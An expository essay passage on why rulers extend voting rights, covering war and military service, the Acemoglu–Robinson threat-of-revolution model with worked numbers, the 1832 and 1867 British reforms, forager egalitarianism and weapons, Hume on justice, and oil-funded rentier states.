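War could also hold back women's suffrage. Calder (2024) traced Union soldiers of the American Civil War to their home towns and found that heavier losses made a town's people less likely to sign petitions for women's votes after the war. One likely reason is that these towns gave priority to the rights of Black Americans, over which the war had been fought.

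*Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) shows that women gained the vote in different ways. In 28 percent of the countries that granted it, a conqueror or colonial power imposed it, and in 15 percent a reform for all citizens included women. The largest group, 44 percent, extended the vote to women gradually after some men already had it. Teele argues that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced competition and expected women to vote for their party. Women's leverage there came from elections in which men had already won the right to vote.

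### Soldiers who are hard to replace

Defenders of the argument can reply that military service wins rights only when soldiers are hard to replace and able to organize. The first condition explains several of the cases where service did not win rights, since a king who can hire Germans or Scots has little reason to bargain with his own subjects. Ferejohn and Rosenbluth argue that in the mountain republics of Switzerland and Austria each person's contribution to defence was vital, and people there tended to govern themselves. Railways later made armies too large to hire at market wages, and many men gained the vote in the following decades. But industry and cities were growing at the same time, so the timing alone is weak evidence that military service won them the vote.

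The Soviet Union badly needed its soldiers in 1942 and had no foreign troops to replace them on that scale, so their failure to win rights has to be explained by their difficulty organizing. Political officers and informers made it very dangerous for Red Army soldiers to act together, whereas British recruits came from a country with unions, parties and a free press. This explanation is plausible, but it attributes much of what British soldiers won to liberties their country already had, rather than to military need. It could also become circular if the only evidence that soldiers could organize is that they won rights.

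The statistical evidence gives the reply limited support. Neither Onorato and colleagues nor Ingesson and colleagues measure how replaceable soldiers were or how freely they could organize. Ingesson and colleagues also did not find the broader democratic reform after wars that we would expect if organized soldiers forced concessions.

Ferejohn worries that professional armies and automated weapons now make ordinary people less important to defence, and that democracy may weaken as a result. So far, the United States has kept a voting right that was linked to the draft. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, it lowered the voting age to 18 after a long campaign under the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote". It ended conscription two years later and has not raised the voting age since.

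## The extension of the vote under threat of revolt

Britain gave the vote to large new groups of men in 1832, 1867 and 1884, decades before it conscripted anyone for a mass army. The 1867 reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million and made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. The rich men in Parliament had good reason to oppose this, because they expected poorer voters to demand higher taxes on the rich.

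In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave poorer men the vote because they feared revolution and could not prevent it by offering anything less. Their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) develops this theory more fully. Garfinkel's argument about automation draws on the theory.

### When revolt pays

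The model has a small rich elite, which rules, and a poor majority. The elite receives a share θ of all income, so the poor receive 1 − θ. If the poor revolt, they always win and take everything, but the upheaval destroys a share μ of what the economy produces. They are then left with 1 − μ. Revolt pays when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, which is the same as

θ > μ.

Suppose total income is 100 units and θ is 0.6, so the elite has 60 units and the poor have 40. A revolt that destroys half of the economy would leave the poor with 50, a gain of 10. The elite would lose all 60 of its units, so it would much rather hand over 10 each year to prevent the revolt. A revolt that destroys 70 units would leave the poor with only 30, so they would not revolt even if the elite gave them nothing. The poor will accept more destruction in a more unequal society.

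The model treats the poor as a single player, but a real revolt has to attract individuals. A labourer who joins one risks being hanged, and if it succeeds he may gain no more than a neighbour who stayed at home. Rebel leaders can encourage people to join by reserving rewards for those who do. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Samuel Popkin's study of the Viet Minh, Vietnam's communist-led independence movement, which gave private plots to peasants who cooperated, although its communist leaders favoured collective farms. Even with such rewards, people rarely stay mobilized for long. The threat of revolt therefore comes and goes, often appearing with a slump, a failed harvest or a lost war.

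### Promises made under threat

When revolt threatens, the elite can promise to keep sharing its income, but once the threat has passed, it still sets the taxes and no longer has a reason to share. This is a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to believe when the promiser will later gain by breaking it.

In one of Acemoglu and Robinson's examples, rebels in New Granada, now Colombia, marched on Bogotá in 1781 to protest against new taxes and a royal tobacco monopoly. By the end of May they numbered perhaps fifteen to twenty thousand and were close to the capital. The archbishop, who effectively controlled the city, accepted all 35 of their demands, and most of the rebels went home. After fresh troops arrived, the government hanged four of the rebels and revoked the agreement.

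Tsar Nicholas II promised civil liberties and an elected assembly, the Duma, in October 1905, while a strike was paralysing Russia's railways. Every new law would need the Duma's approval, but the tsar kept the power to appoint ministers and dissolve the assembly. He dissolved the first Duma in July 1906 and the second in June 1907, and his government changed the election law to favour large landowners. Because the people Russians elected did not control the government, the tsar could take back much of what he had granted.

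The rebels in these cases accepted promises that turned out to be worthless. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rebels accept such promises because they cannot know in advance whether a ruler will keep his word, and may prefer that risk to continuing a dangerous revolt.

### How often the threat returns

In the model, the threat of revolt appears in any given year with probability q, and the elite pays transfers only in the years when it does. If q is high, the poor can expect the transfers to continue because the threat will return often. If q is low, they expect one or two payments and then nothing, so they revolt while they can unless the elite gives them the vote, which lets them set taxes themselves every year.

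To put numbers on this, suppose the most the poor can obtain through taxes is 15 units a year, and ignore any waste that taxes cause. With the vote, the poor have 55 units every year and the elite has 45. Suppose also that people value income next year at nine-tenths of income this year. In a year of threat, a promise to pay 15 units whenever the threat returns is then worth as much to the poor as a steady yearly income of

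40 + 15 × [1 − 0.9(1 − q)].

The term in square brackets is the value of a transfer paid only in years of threat, as a fraction of the value of one paid every year. If q is 0.5, the fraction is 0.55 and the promise is worth about 48.3 units a year. Revolt is worth 50, so the poor reject the promise. If q is 0.8, the promise is worth 52.3 and the poor accept it. The promise and revolt are worth the same when q is about 0.63.

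A well-organized working class, which can threaten revolt often, may therefore get welfare payments instead of power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century but became a democracy only in 1919. Bismarck introduced social insurance partly to prevent revolution, while Britain and France, with weaker labour movements, extended the franchise. But this explanation depends on judging that the imperial parliament, which German men already elected, had too little power for Germany to count as a democracy.

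### Repression

The elite can also use force. In the book's version of the model, repression always works and destroys a share κ of everyone's income in the year the elite uses it. If the elite had to choose only once, it would repress if κ were below 0.25, because it would then keep 60 × (1 − κ), which is more than the 45 it keeps after extending the vote.

Greater inequality makes revolt more attractive to the poor and repression more attractive to the rich, who would lose more under democracy. In a fairly equal society the poor have no reason to revolt, and in a very unequal one the rich will accept heavy losses to keep control. The theory therefore predicts that elites are most likely to concede the vote when inequality is moderate.

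When threats recur, their frequency also affects the choice. The elite pays for repression only in years of threat, but it pays democracy's higher taxes every year. The comparison below uses the same numbers as above and assumes that repression destroys half of that year's income. Incomes are steady yearly equivalents, valued in a year of threat.

| Chance of a threat each year (q) | Poor's income from the best promise | Elite's income with transfers | Elite's income with the vote | Elite's income with repression | Elite's choice |
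|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45.6 (they revolt) | 0 | 45 | 48.9 | Repression |
| 0.5 | 48.3 (they revolt) | 0 | 45 | 43.5 | The vote |
| 0.8 | 52.3 (they accept) | 50 | 45 | 35.4 | Transfers |

The elite extends the vote only when q lies between about 0.44 and 0.63. Below that range, occasional repression costs the elite less than permanent taxes, and above it the poor believe the promise. The numbers are invented, and others would widen, narrow or remove the range, but the calculation shows that the commitment problem leads to democracy only if repression is also expensive or unreliable.

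In practice, repression can fail, which makes it riskier than this calculation suggests. In December 1989 Romania's government ordered its army to suppress demonstrators, and the army changed sides. Six months earlier, Chinese soldiers had obeyed when the Communist Party sent tanks into Beijing. An elite that expects its soldiers to refuse has far more reason to offer the vote.

### The case of 1832

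The Great Reform Act of 1832 is the most closely studied test of the theory. Britain had seen two decades of unrest, including machine-breaking by textile workers, the killing of demonstrators at Peterloo in Manchester in 1819, and the Swing riots of 1830, when farm labourers destroyed threshing machines and demanded higher pay. Earl Grey, the prime minister, told Parliament that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution" and that nobody opposed universal suffrage more firmly than he did. Grey had a reason to exaggerate the danger, because he was trying to win over landowners who disliked the bill, but his argument could only have worked if they found it plausible.

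Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether violence changed how people voted. The Swing riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, which had the same restricted electorate of about 344,000 voters. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the share of each constituency's seats that pro-reform politicians won in 1831. They found that voters who had experienced the violence first-hand were more likely to elect reformers, as the theory predicts of a frightened elite.

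It is less certain that the riots decided the election. That conclusion depends on estimates that use an outside source of variation in riots to separate their effect from other local differences. These estimates are two to five times as large as those from simple regressions. Gaps of that size can appear when the effect varies between places or does not grow steadily with the number of riots, so the direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size.

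*What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck, 2019) compares three possible motives behind the House of Commons vote on the reform bill in March 1831: public opinion, political advantage and fear of revolution. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part, and some members backed the bill because it suited them politically. Violent unrest had some influence on members from urban areas but not on those from rural ones.

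The Act also fits the basic model badly. After it passed, about 813,000 people could vote and some 23 million could not. Acemoglu and Robinson note that, in their model, giving the vote to only part of the population works as a commitment only if the poor become the majority of voters. The farm labourers who had rioted got nothing from the reform, and the courts sent hundreds of them to prison colonies in Australia. A more natural reading is that the elite won over the middle classes to keep them from joining the poor. The book adds a middle class to the model partly to cover such cases.

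The reform of 1867 fits the theory better, because it did give many workers the vote. Lord John Russell had proposed reform several times in the 1850s, but the country was calm and the Commons saw no need for it. A sharp economic downturn followed, and in July 1866 crowds demanding the vote rioted in Hyde Park. Parliament passed the reform the next year.

### Revolutions in neighbouring countries

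One country's history cannot show whether unrest generally leads to reform. Simply comparing the years of riots and reforms across countries would not settle it either, because a weak government may face riots and grant concessions without one causing the other, and people may riot because they expect reform.

Aidt and Jensen avoided part of this problem by using revolutions in neighbouring countries as their measure of the threat. An uprising abroad can inspire people at home and alarm their rulers, but the home government is unlikely to have caused it. In their two samples of European countries, reform was more likely when a country's neighbours were in upheaval. An earlier version of their study also found little support for modernization theory, which attributes democracy to rising incomes, education and urban life.

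Revolutions abroad spread ideas as well as fear, and a citizen who reads that the French have won the vote may decide that he deserves it too. Neighbouring countries also tend to suffer slumps and wars at the same time, as in 1918, when defeated armies were in revolt in Germany and the Swedish elite faced mass protests. The results fit the theory of concession under threat, but they are not enough to separate it completely from these other explanations.

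*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, combines the European evidence with a study of African countries. Drought can lead to riots because people who earn less from farming have less to lose by protesting, and because many of them move into crowded towns. According to Naked Capitalism's *Democracy and the Threat of Revolution* (2015), the researchers estimated that riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. This estimate assumes that drought affects politics only through riots. If drought also weakens governments by cutting their revenue, the effect of the riots is smaller than this.

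### An elite that gains from more voters

Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that an elite may widen the franchise without a threat from below. When few people vote, politicians can win elections by giving particular voters favours such as jobs, contracts and pensions. As the electorate grows, these favours are spread too thinly to win elections, so politicians compete by offering programmes that benefit everyone. If these programmes are valuable enough, most of the elite is better off with a larger electorate.

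For example, suppose a town has 200 voters and a budget of £1,000, which could pay for a drainage system worth £7 to each resident. A candidate who promises the drains will lose to one who promises 101 voters £9.90 each in favours, so the drains don't get built. Now suppose the vote is extended to 1,000 people. A candidate who divides the money among a bare majority can offer each of them less than £2, so the candidate who promises drains wins. Each of the original 200 voters now gets £7 instead of an average of £5, so a voter who can't be sure of getting favours should support extending the vote.

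Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's account, Lizzeri and Persico's predicts that a majority of the elite will want reform even in quiet times. Acemoglu and Robinson quote leading politicians who did not want it. Lord Elcho, who opposed the 1866 bill, said that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich", and between 1859 and 1865 the Liberal prime minister and the Conservative leader cooperated to keep the issue of suffrage out of Parliament. This evidence favours the theory of threats, at least for 1867, although opponents of a reform are often more vocal than people who expect to gain from it.

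Taxes and public spending after reform are less helpful for choosing between the accounts. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900. Acemoglu and Robinson see this as the redistribution that elites promised by extending the vote. But schools and clean water can also benefit the rich, who need healthy neighbours and literate employees, so Lizzeri and Persico's account can explain much of the same spending. The later figures are even harder to interpret because the First World War greatly increased taxes everywhere.

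*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* offers a related explanation of the 1832 Act, in which an elite widens the vote when it cannot pay for a valuable public project by itself, because people contribute more readily to a state in which they have a say. This explanation resembles Bates and Lien's bargain over taxes, and it fits 1832 better than 1867, since the new voters of 1832 were largely people with property.

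Party competition is another possible motive. The Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, then passed a more radical one the next year, perhaps hoping that the new voters would reward him. But his reform enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns and only 45 percent in the counties, where his party was strongest, and the Conservatives lost the 1868 election. Disraeli may have expected to win, but it is hard to see why a plan to win votes would have favored the towns. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was inevitable and tried to shape it to their advantage.

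### Conquered or granted

In *Conquered or Granted?*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski (2009) used worldwide data on suffrage since the first representative institutions to ask whether excluded groups had forced their way in or incumbent elites had admitted them voluntarily. He found that extensions to poorer classes were mostly responses to revolutionary threats. Extensions to women seem to have followed electoral calculation instead, which agrees with Teele's findings on party competition. The reasons given by the politicians involved supported these statistical results.

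Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the women's vote in Britain mainly to changing attitudes. They add that women's suffrage did not threaten to move much income from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist it. Changing attitudes are a less convincing explanation for votes for poor men, because the books of Rousseau and Paine circulated widely in Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became democracies only about a hundred years later. Ideas may still have mattered both to the people who demanded the vote and to those who granted it.

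The evidence is strongest for the claim that the threat of revolt affected when poor men got the vote, and weaker for the claim that elites extended the vote because their promises were not credible. Aidt and Franck, Aidt and Jensen, and Przeworski measure threats and reforms, but not whether the poor disbelieved elites' promises or would have been satisfied by more believable ones.

### Why nothing but the vote would do

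Acemoglu and Robinson consider the three usual ways of solving a commitment problem. A shopkeeper who sells on credit can ask the customer to sign a contract that a court will enforce, but this does not work when the promiser controls the courts, as a ruling elite does. The shopkeeper can also refuse to serve customers who don't pay. The threat of losing future dealings can help keep rulers honest too, but only if they care enough about the future and have enough to lose. Finally, the shopkeeper can take a cheque dated for next month, so that he decides whether to collect the money. Extending the vote works in the same way, because the people who want the transfers then decide whether to pay them.

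Both sides therefore gain from the vote only because the elite has no other way to make its promise credible. In the example with q at 0.5, the poor reject the elite's promise, and without the vote they would revolt and take everything. With the vote, the elite keeps 45 units. If an outside body could force the elite to honour its promise, the elite could instead offer a permanent transfer of 10 units, which would leave the poor as well off as a revolt would. The elite would keep 50 units and all of its political power. An impartial enforcer, such as an AI system that neither side could overrule, would remove the elite's reason to extend the vote.

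The vote is not a perfect commitment either, because a government can withdraw it. Acemoglu and Robinson's first model assumes that this can't happen, but France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, then excluded 2.8 million of them in 1850, and a coup followed in 1851. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, the elite can stage a coup when it loses too much under democracy, and very unequal societies may switch repeatedly between democracy and rule by the elite. An elite has less reason to concede the vote if it expects the new majority to be ruthless, so the majority may also need to show restraint.

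The African National Congress faced this problem in South Africa's 1994 election, the first in which all adults could vote. With more than two-thirds of the seats, it could have rewritten the constitution alone, and that prospect might have frightened white South Africans into moving their money abroad or trying to undermine the new government. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the party's leaders understood that they might not be able to resist using that power, and tried to avoid winning that many seats.

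## Forager bands and rough equality of force

Nineteenth-century elites had police and soldiers, so the poor could threaten them only in large numbers. A forager band, a camp of perhaps thirty people who live by hunting and gathering, has no police or soldiers, and one angry person with a bow may be enough to stop a man who tries to rule the others. Forager bands therefore provide the most direct evidence on rough equality of force between individuals.

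Thomas Hobbes built his political theory on this kind of equality. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651), he wrote that the weakest person has strength enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining others who face the same danger. He used this rough parity to argue for both absolute rule and equal rights. Without a government, he thought, people who can all kill one another live in fear and have reason to strike first, so they should submit to a ruler with almost unlimited power. But he also argued, in chapter 15, that people must treat one another as equals, because those who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms.

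### Hume's weak creatures

In his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He argued that we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that they would keep their possessions only as long as we allowed it. He added that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" toward them as toward these creatures, and to throw off justice and even humanity. He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, although women could usually charm their way out of it and share in men's rights.

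Most commentators take Hume to mean that justice applies only between people of roughly equal power. Critics, including Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, object that the weak need justice most. Cruise (2020) replies in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* that Hume required people to depend on each other, not to be equally strong. Hume tests each condition of justice by imagining its two extremes, such as unlimited plenty and desperate shortage in the case of goods. He describes creatures too weak to resist us and, just afterward, people so self-sufficient that they never need anyone else. Since the opposite of complete independence is complete dependence, Cruise concludes that the weak creatures fall outside justice because they depend on us entirely and can offer us nothing. Cruise also points out that many animals are stronger than we are, yet Hume does not think we owe them justice.

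One difficulty for Cruise is that Hume's creatures obey orders and own things we covet, so their masters do gain from them. A master can depend on his slaves for every meal and still give them no rights, much as Russian landowners depended on their serfs. Hume may have underrated this possibility. Class notes from Pomona College cite a passage in his earlier *Treatise* where he says that other people can take away our bodily advantages but can't benefit from them. Slave owners did benefit from other people's bodies, and Hume knew about slavery and thought it barbaric.

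Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, takes the equality in question to be the ability to make one's resentment felt. She argues that Hume had men and women in mind. The *Treatise* did not mention equality of power, but its discussion of the stricter rules of chastity that society imposed on women raised the question of whether women could really be parties to such rules. Baier's reading fits the example of women better than a test of physical strength does, because the women Hume describes win their rights without being as strong as men. It is also close to the idea of leverage, since a person can make her resentment felt by withholding something as well as by fighting.

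On Baier's most charitable reading, Hume meant that the weak cannot count on rules made by the strong to protect them. That is a prediction, and someone can accept it without accepting that the weak have no claim to justice. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, separates three sets of conditions that are easy to run together:

- Justice is needed when rules for settling conflicts would make people better off.
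- Justice emerges when such rules, or conventions or motives that do the same work, actually develop.
- Justice applies when it makes sense to call an arrangement just or unjust.

Estlund argues that justice applies wherever people's interests or judgments put them at odds. Suppose several people each have a dying parent, and there is only one dose of the medicine that would save them. Who should get it is a question of justice even if nobody is selfish or wicked. It is harder for rules to emerge, because the strong may do better without them and can block any that would require them to give something up. That doesn't show that a just rule must benefit the strong. In Hume's example of weak creatures living under stronger masters, rules protecting the creatures would probably never emerge, but justice would still apply because both groups want the same goods. Estlund says he does not argue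 for the claim that justice can require an arrangement that isn't in everyone's interest, so a strict contractarian can still disagree.

### How a band stops a would-be chief

Anthropologists used to explain the equality of foragers largely by their poverty, since people who carry everything they own cannot pile up wealth. Hawkes objects in *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies* that great apes have no wealth either, yet their males form dominance hierarchies.

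In *Egalitarian Societies* (1982), James Woodburn, who had lived with the Hadza of Tanzania, drew attention to their weapons. Hadza men hunt with bows and poisoned arrows. A man with a grievance can shoot his enemy in his sleep or ambush him while he hunts alone, and there is no effective protection against either. Nobody can monopolize weapons, because peoples like the Hadza use simple tools and weapons that are easy to acquire and replace, as Woodburn writes in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies*. They also eat their food within days instead of storing it, so a family with an overbearing neighbour can move to another camp and lose very little. Poisoned arrows and freedom of movement both protect the Hadza, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

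The anthropologist Christopher Boehm put more weight on deliberate group action. His *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993) argues that such societies have a reversed hierarchy, in which followers dominate their leaders. Followers begin with mild measures. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people make fun of the meat a successful hunter brings home so that he doesn't start to think of himself as a chief. If a man goes on giving orders, others ignore him or move away. As a last resort they kill him, which is easier where nobody has bodyguards or a loyal police force. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who had made his own deals with outsiders, and !Kung communities have executed extremely aggressive men. Where families avenge their dead, killing a bully could start a feud unless his own clan does it.

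Boehm drew on published accounts of 48 small societies around the world, including farmers and herders as well as foragers. He found reports of killings in only some of them. He looked for ways of restraining leaders in societies already known for their equality, so the survey cannot show how often people tried the same methods and failed. It also depends on what visiting anthropologists happened to see or hear about, and Boehm later called the evidence slim. For *Moral Origins* (2012) he chose a more uniform set of 50 mobile forager societies, leaving out those most changed by trade, horses or settled life.

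Boehm thought that foragers also hold common values that condemn bossiness. If they had fully absorbed these values, they would share food even when nobody could punish them for keeping more. In an experiment described in the press release *Egalitarianism among hunter-gatherers*, Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and colleagues (2026) interviewed 117 Hadza adults in private, away from camp. Each started with more or less food than an unnamed campmate, and could give food to the campmate or take food from them. Many accepted inequality that favoured them. A single experiment with food cannot settle how Hadza people feel about power, but it suggests that everyday sharing relies heavily on neighbours who can demand a share. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) define egalitarian societies as ones where circumstances let most people secure their own access to resources, status and autonomy.

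### Why weapons help the weak

In *Zoon Politikon* (2015), Herbert Gintis, Carel van Schaik and Boehm argue that weapons changed human politics long before farming. Apes can form coalitions against a dominant male, but they have to fight him with their hands and teeth, and he may badly injure several of them. Early humans began to hunt large animals with spears, which could also kill a sleeping or outnumbered man at little risk to the attackers. Members of a group also depended on each other for meat and for raising children. A strong man could no longer rule by force alone, so groups followed people who could persuade them. Gintis and colleagues think this favoured language and intelligence over many generations. Hierarchy returned when people began to accumulate wealth, which let a ruler pay others to fight for him.

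The biologist Paul Bingham (1999) had already explained, using a simple model of combat, why weapons that work at a distance help a group against an individual. Suppose n people throw stones at a strong man who can hit back at only one of them at a time. They bring him down n times as fast as one person would, so he lands only 1/n as many blows. Those blows are shared among n people, which means that each attacker takes on average

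B / n²

blows, where B is the number a lone attacker would take. If B is 9, each of three attackers takes one blow on average, and each of six takes a quarter of one. In a hand-to-hand fight, only a few people can reach him at once, so adding more attackers helps much less.

The model assumes that the attackers act together and that the strong man has no friends, and either assumption may be false. As in a revolt, each person has a reason to leave the dangerous part to someone else, and weapons reduce the danger without removing this temptation. People still have to agree on who the bully is and trust each other not to warn him. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), Boehm argues that human groups manage this through shared moral judgments backed by collective punishment. He also thinks that the common ancestor of humans and African apes probably already formed coalitions against bullies, in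 which case spears strengthened an older habit. Researchers have to rely on apes, recent foragers and archaeological remains to infer how much weapons, language and coalitions each mattered hundreds of thousands of years ago.

### Orwell's simple and complex weapons

George Orwell applied a similar idea to states in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in *Tribune* in October 1945. He argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, as tanks, battleships and bombers are, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He considered rifles, muskets and longbows democratic weapons, and wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak" as long as there is no answer to it. He thought the musket made the American and French revolutions possible, and that cheap rifles later let the Boers and others fight large empires. He feared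 that only a few states would be able to afford the atom bomb, and that they would divide the world between them and be impossible to overthrow. For AI agents, compute is more like the expensive weapons than the cheap ones.

Whether others can counter a weapon matters a great deal. Woodburn thought Hadza men were safe from domination partly because nobody could guard against an ambush. A government facing rebels with rifles, however, can respond with artillery.

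Orwell's account also leaves out who controls the weapons. Cheap weapons help ordinary people only if those people can keep them and act together without an officer's orders. Louis XIV's soldiers had muskets but no say in government, and they fired on their officers' orders, whereas a Hadza man makes his own bow and decides when to use it.

### Unequal foragers

In *Human Social Organization During the Late Pleistocene* (2022), Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki challenge an assumption behind Boehm's account, shared by many researchers, that all humans lived in small, mobile and fairly equal bands until about twelve thousand years ago. They reviewed evidence on peoples without farming in 34 regions and found that these peoples often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups. On the Northwest Coast of North America, where families lived on salmon and stored it for the winter, chiefs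 owned slaves. The Calusa of Florida lived mainly by fishing and had a king. Singh and Glowacki also examined finds from 27 Middle Stone Age sites and concluded that societies had probably varied in this way for more than a hundred thousand years.

They argue in part that recent foragers are a poor sample of past ones. Farmers and states took the richest coasts and river valleys, so the bands that anthropologists visited in the twentieth century mostly lived in deserts, forests and other places nobody else wanted. McCall and Widerquist, in *The Evolution of Equality* (2015), likewise criticise researchers who assume that because many modern foragers are strongly egalitarian, early humans must have been too.

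The archaeological side of the challenge is less secure. Settled camps and heavy use of shellfish show that people had the means to support inequality, but not who gave orders. Rich graves are also ambiguous. At Sungir in Russia, mourners buried two children with thousands of ivory beads about 34,000 years ago, which suggests inherited rank but might reflect a ritual or a remarkable death.

The dispute matters more for how long people have lived as equals than for how equality works in a Hadza camp. But the unequal foragers limit what rough equality of force can explain. Men on the Northwest Coast also had bows and clubs, and a sleeping chief was physically as vulnerable as a sleeping Hadza hunter. But the chief was better protected, because stored salmon could feed relatives and followers who guarded him. A family that left the village gave up its place on the river, and a slave who fled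 risked capture in the territory he had to cross. Equal strength between individuals therefore seems to protect people only where they can easily leave and nobody can support a group of fighters.

### Whom the bands protected

Even the most equal bands fell well short of liberal rights. A group that can kill a bully can also kill someone who is merely unpopular. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed people they regarded as sorcerers, and the accused had no judge and no fixed rules of evidence. Boehm left such cases out of his evidence because it was unclear whether the Gebusi were consciously choosing aggressive people. The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded 22 killings among the !Kung between 1920 and 1955, all by men. That is about 29 a year for every 100,000 people, several times the US rate at the time.

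Boehm writes that foragers' equality often applies more to men than to women, although women in mobile bands had far more political influence than women in ancient Athens, and such bands kept no slaves. Weapons may explain part of the inequality between men and women, since men owned the bows and spears in most of these societies. But weapons are not the whole explanation, because Hadza women can leave a husband and feed themselves by gathering, while women elsewhere had much less freedom under men with similar weapons. In Aboriginal Australia, older men commonly decided whom their female relatives would marry. Woodburn treated these rights over women as a kind of long-term property and did not class Aboriginal societies with the Hadza. In parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, men killed rivals who tried to dominate them. These men had a strong interest in stopping any one man from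 ruling the others, but no similar interest in giving up their control over women.

Strangers in camp had even less protection, since they had no relatives there to avenge them or friends to join them against an attacker. A band could also stop protecting one of its own men. When the Iliaura of central Australia wanted to be rid of a man they considered quarrelsome and strong in magic, they handed him over to a vengeance party from the neighbouring Arunta. The weapons that protected the Hadza from each other did little against farmers, herders and colonial officials, who outnumbered them and took much of their land.

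## Oil states, where the government needs few of its subjects

Stored salmon let a chief on the Northwest Coast support the followers who guarded him. Oil can do the same for a modern government on a far larger scale, and producing it takes very few workers. A government that sells oil abroad can pay its soldiers, police and officials without taxing its other subjects or needing their labour. If rulers grant rights to people they need, we would expect such governments to grant few. Most of the large oil exporters of the Middle East have never been democracies.

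### What makes a state a rentier

A rentier state lives on income, such as oil sales, that it earns without taxing its population. The standard definition comes from the Egyptian economist Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, who named four conditions:

- Rent, which is income from owning something rather than from work or risk, dominates the economy.
- The rent comes from abroad.
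- Only a few people produce it, and everyone else distributes or spends it.
- The government receives most of it.

The Arab oil states easily qualified as rentier states. When Beblawi wrote, oil supplied more than 90 percent of their government revenue but employed 2 to 3 percent of their workers. A country that lives off foreign tourists doesn't qualify, because much of its population has to work to earn the money.

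These governments shared their oil money generously. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its value, to give them a stake in the new state. Governments across the Gulf also provided schools, hospitals and office jobs. Beblawi thought that citizens who paid almost no tax demanded far less political participation, and that they received these benefits as favours from the ruler. The Gulf states show that people can be well provided for without having much say in government.

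Gulf employers still needed workers, but they could recruit them abroad. The law reserved most trades and professions for citizens, so a foreigner had to work under the name of a local sponsor, who took a share of the proceeds. These workers had little leverage despite the demand for labour, because an employer could send one home and hire another.

The Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla has argued that the Gulf economies are now "post-rentier". A 2026 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center disputes this and finds rents throughout the Middle East.

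### How oil might prevent democracy

The political scientist Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, proposed three explanations for why oil hinders democracy. In the first, a government uses oil money to keep its subjects quiet. It taxes them lightly, hands out jobs and favours, and prevents independent groups from forming. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Bates and Lien's theory of taxation would predict this, since a ruler with oil no longer has to bargain with people who can hide their goods.

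The second explanation is repression. During an oil boom in the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo built up its army and trained a presidential guard.

Ross's third explanation is that oil makes a country rich without changing how most people work. Elsewhere, economic growth moves people into factories and offices, where they learn specialized skills that make them harder to replace and give them bargaining power. Oil wealth can leave a country with few such workers.

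Some specialists doubt the argument about taxes. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but little pressure for democracy.

### The statistical dispute

Ross tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and measured oil wealth by fuel exports as a share of GDP. He then estimated how oil affected a country's score five years later, allowing for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the OECD group of rich countries, and worldwide trends.

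Fuel exports of about 45 percent of GDP, as in Nigeria or Kuwait, lowered a country's score by 1.5 points. The drop was larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people found oil worth $10 billion a year, its predicted score would fall by 0.93 points at an income of $800 a head and by 0.16 points at $8,000.

Exports of metals and other minerals were also associated with less democracy, but exports of food and other farm products were not. Farming employs far more people for the same revenue, and the money usually goes to private sellers. This contrast supports the idea that rights depend on how many people a government needs.

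Ross had weaker evidence for his three explanations. The estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 percent when he accounted for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits and goods, which suggests that low taxes explain only a small part of the effect. The effect of taxes also disappeared within two or three years. Accounting for military spending reduced the oil effect by 6 percent. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce. Countries with more of their workers in industry were more democratic, but Ross found little evidence that oil kept people out of industrial jobs. He had employment figures for only 76 countries.

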